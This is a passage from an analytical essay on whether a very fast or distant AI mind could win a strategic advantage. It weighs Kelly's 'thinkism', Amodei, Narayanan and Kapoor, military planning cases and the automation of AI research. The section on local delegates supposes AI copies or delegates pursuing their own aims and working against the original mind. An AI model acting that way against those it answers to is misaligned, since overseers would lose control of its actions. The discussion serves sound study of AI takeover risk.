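Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objected in 2008 to the idea that a superhuman AI would transform the world almost instantly. On his blog, The Technium, he called the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism." Scientists don't know enough about how cells age, for example, and he argued that no amount of reading and thinking would supply the missing facts. Finding them takes experiments, which often can't go faster than the biological processes they study. He concluded that discovery might speed up a great deal, but not in a day.

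Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a more detailed version of this argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He asked how much an extra unit of intelligence adds when other things are scarce, and listed five limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He still thought that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

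By Amdahl's law, faster thinking can give a tenfold speed-up only if thinking takes up at least 90 per cent of the time. In the eight-and-a-half-year drug programme of the previous section, it took up 18 per cent. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on AI reducing the waiting as well. One reason he gives for thinking it might is that trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. Nobody has yet shown that AI can regularly find more effective drugs.

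Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, point to the delays that follow an invention. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people and firms to adopt those products as separate steps. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and their work. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that an AI, however intelligent, could forecast political events much better than a trained person can, because so much depends on chance. If they are right, a fast mind's plans for a conflict would often fail for reasons it couldn't have foreseen.

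The account of adoption in "Fast but Far Away" applies less well to conflict. Hospitals wait for evidence, training and approval before adopting new technology, but an army that fears defeat may accept untested equipment, and criminals do not need approval.

Yudkowsky had already replied to this line of argument in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). A human race with many more geniuses than ours receives coded pictures from outside its universe, years apart. People spend the gaps extracting everything they can from each picture. They work out the senders' physics and eventually persuade someone outside to mix chemicals that give them tools in that universe. Yudkowsky argued that scientists use only a small part of the evidence in each observation. He claimed that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a possible theory of gravity by the third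 frame of a falling apple.

Considering a theory is not enough to know whether it is true. Newton's and Einstein's theories give predictions for a falling apple that differ by about one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. A fast mind could list both theories, but it would need better measurements to choose between them.

The information an experiment provides limits how much faster thought can help. Finding the one good catalyst among 1,024 equally likely candidates takes 10 bits of information. Testing a single candidate for success or failure provides only about 0.011 bits on average, because the candidate will almost certainly fail, and thinking longer about that result cannot extract more information from it. If the instrument also records how the molecules bind, the same test may reveal something about hundreds of other candidates, and a better thinker could use more of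 that record.

Yudkowsky's view has some historical support. In 1859, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 without any new observation of Mercury, so useful evidence had been available for 56 years. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which in 2020 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as a laboratory could measure them, supports both sides. It can save months of work on a protein, but it was trained on about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over half a century.

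Kelly was therefore right to reject the idea of an instant transformation. His argument is less useful for judging strategic advantage, because slow experiments delay every competitor. If two rivals each need a year of tests, the one that chooses its tests better may still finish months ahead. The value of that lead depends on whether the other side can copy the result or do damage in the meantime.

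### Sending a local delegate

The distant mind can leave some decisions to a local delegate. Sandberg compares it with an empire that has to give power to local governors because its messages travel slowly.

The rover's navigation software and TORSI's written instructions show that delegation can work. In both cases, the designers could test the delegate's instructions beforehand, and nobody was trying to defeat them. Under those conditions, distance may be almost no disadvantage.

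Suppose a delegate handles most events by itself and refers a share *u* of them to the remote mind, with a round-trip delay of *D*. The average wait is then *uD*. If the mind is on Mars at its farthest and one event in a hundred is referred, the average is about 27 seconds. That would be acceptable in a warehouse where an unusual parcel can sit on a shelf for three-quarters of an hour. But the average is misleading if the unusual events are also the urgent ones, as they often are in a hospital or a power station.

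Opponents make this worse because they can look for events that nobody prepared for. In 2023, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a program that could normally beat any human. He used a weakness that another computer program had found by playing against the Go program repeatedly. The Go program's training hadn't covered that kind of attack. A remote mind facing such an opponent would have to find the weakness before the opponent did, or receive reports of the early defeats and send a correction before the later ones mattered.

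A more capable delegate could improvise, but it would need more computing power at the scene. Perhaps the distant mind could send a copy of itself. A model with a trillion parameters, stored in one byte each, contains 8 trillion bits. Sending it would take about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit fibre, but 18 days over a 5-megabit link to Mars. The copy would then need hardware and power to run. An ordinary AI server with eight chips draws about 10 kilowatts, while the Perseverance rover's generator supplies about 110 watts. If the local hardware can run the full copy at full speed, distance is no longer a problem, but the copy is then a local mind that doesn't need the distant one for quick decisions.

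The third difficulty is divided control. On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were approaching each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend, and moments later a device in their cockpit told them to climb. They followed the controller, but the other plane's device had told its crew to descend too, and the planes collided, killing all 71 people aboard. The controller didn't know what the devices had advised. Either the controller or the devices, acting alone, could have prevented the accident. Aviation authorities later made clear that pilots must follow the device, which shows that people can settle this kind of conflict in advance if they have recognised it.

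Delegates may also have aims of their own. Richard Wellesley governed British India from 1798 to 1805, when a letter from London took about half a year to arrive. The East India Company's directors wanted peace and low costs, but he fought expensive wars that greatly enlarged the company's territory. He had usually finished a campaign before they could object to it.

An exact copy of the remote mind would at least start with the same aims. Hanson expects copies of the same person to trust one another more than families or identical twins do now, but notes that each copy begins to have different experiences as soon as it exists. Two copies that want the same thing can still work against each other if they have different information. One of Henson's readers, Tim Freeman, thought that a fast civilisation might spread through space anyway, as many "squabbling fiefdoms". In that case, the original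 mind's descendants would have won a great deal, but the original mind might control very little of it.

### Deciding the contest before it starts

Quick reactions may not matter much in a conflict if one side has already made the other's reactions useless. According to this argument, planning, design and positioning take months and largely determine what happens in the fast phase. A mind that plans better could therefore win even if it always reacted more slowly than its opponent.

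On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force in a few hours, nearly all of it on the ground. Israel's air force had worked on the plan for years and practised it repeatedly. Quick reactions could not help Egyptian pilots whose aircraft had already been destroyed. A planner on Mars could in principle have done most of the preparatory work. The attack also needed recent information, such as which airfields the Egyptian bombers were using, but Israeli commanders could update this shortly before take-off.

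France's plan for 1940 shows how preparation can go wrong. French commanders expected the main German attack to come through Belgium and planned to meet it there with their best mobile forces. Their expectation was close to Germany's original plan. In January, a German aircraft carrying secret plans came down in Belgium, and over the next few weeks the German command moved its main effort south to the Ardennes. In March, the French commander Maurice Gamelin committed more of his mobile reserve to the north. When the attack began on 10 May, many of the troops he needed were in the wrong place, and German tanks reached the Channel ten days later.

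Gamelin's headquarters had no radio, so slow communication made his position worse. A much faster thinker in the same headquarters would have had the same late reports and misplaced army. Thinking faster in March could have helped if it had led the French to take the possibility of an attack through the Ardennes seriously.

In October 1973, Egypt gained an advantage by following a careful plan, then lost it by abandoning the plan. Its army crossed the Suez Canal and stayed where its missiles could protect it from Israeli aircraft. Israel's first counter-attacks failed. On 14 October, Egyptian tanks advanced beyond the missiles' cover to relieve pressure on Syria, and Egypt lost about 250 of them in a day.

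A simple model shows how plans age. Suppose a plan depends on *m* independent assumptions, each of which fails at a rate *r*. The probability that all of them still hold after time *t* is

e^(−*mrt*).

A plan might depend on 20 assumptions that each fail at a rate of 1 per cent a month. If people need six months to write the plan and six more to move equipment into place, the chance that every assumption still holds at the end is 9 per cent. If a faster mind writes the plan in an hour, using newer information, the chance after the same six months of moving equipment is 30 per cent. Sending the plan from Mars when it is farthest from Earth lowers that chance by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Fast thought more than triples the chance in this example, but the plan will still probably need changing.

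The model leaves out opponents who deliberately make a plan obsolete, as Germany did in 1940, and plans with several options, which can survive a failed assumption. The historical cases can't show how often planning beats quick reactions, since historians write more about surprise attacks than about plans that commanders quietly abandoned. They do support the claim that positioning can matter more than quick reactions. But a distant mind could win this way only if it could revise its plan in time, or if the conflict ended before the plan became outdated. A war that lasts a few hours may meet the second condition.

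### AI research

AI research looks like an exception to the argument that the physical world sets the pace. A researcher writes a program and a computer runs it, so nobody has to wait for crops to grow or recruit patients. If AI systems did this work, they might build better successors, which would do the research faster still. This reasoning depends on the assumptions that AI research happens almost entirely inside computers and that a shortage of thought holds it back.

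The first assumption is mostly true until the researchers need more chips. Building a chip factory takes years, and a large training run can last for months. Distance is not a problem for experiments on existing machines as long as the mind is beside them.

The second assumption is harder to test. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a small demonstration called autoresearch. In it, an AI agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the result improves. This allows about 12 experiments an hour. Karpathy reported that after about 700 attempts, the agent had found about 20 improvements, which together cut the time to train a model to GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

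If the agent needs a minute to think before each five-minute run, it manages 10 experiments an hour, and an infinitely fast agent would manage 12. Using a hundred machines instead of one would allow up to 1,200. If the agent were on Mars when the planet was farthest from Earth, and the machine were on Earth, it could run only about 1.2 an hour, unless it sent many experiments in each message. The agent's choices also matter, since about 97 per cent of its changes weren't worth keeping. A better researcher might have found the same 20 useful changes with far fewer attempts.

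Small, quick experiments may also miss the most valuable ideas. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined an estimate that better methods had made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their tests on small models and a survey of other work accounted for less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the rest came from methods whose benefit grows with model size, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A fast mind with only a few chips might try such a method, see a modest improvement and underestimate it.

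Economists describe this problem by asking how well one input can replace another. Let *K* be the computing power available for experiments and *L* the amount of research thinking, both set to 1 today. A standard formula for research output is

(½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ depends on how easily thought can stand in for experiments. If ρ is −1, infinite thought with the same computers can only double the output. If ρ is 0.5, output keeps rising as thought increases. So the whole argument turns on a number that nobody knows well. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in 2025 from the spending of four AI companies. One version of their model implied that thought can replace computing power quite easily. When they took into account that experiments have to grow along with the largest models, it implied that thought can hardly replace it at all.

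Company spending gives some support to the second answer. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, most of it on experiments and other work rather than the final training of released models. A company that could easily reason its way to the results would have little reason to pay so much for them. But OpenAI may also have been short of good researchers. If so, AI systems that can do research would raise output until computing power became the limit.

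An AI system's thinking uses computing power too. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took thousands of agents, and GPT-6 Astra solved more of the Erdős problems when it had a larger budget. Those were mathematics problems, so the agents didn't have to wait for experiments. In AI research, a chip running an agent can't run an experiment at the same time, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between thinking and experiments.

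Better methods can loosen that limit. The 11 per cent cut in training time that Karpathy's agent found would let the same machine do about 12 per cent more training of that kind. If each round of improvements makes the next one easier to find, progress could accelerate without new chips. If the easy improvements run out first, progress will slow until someone builds more chips. Karpathy's result covers only one small model, so it can't show which will happen.
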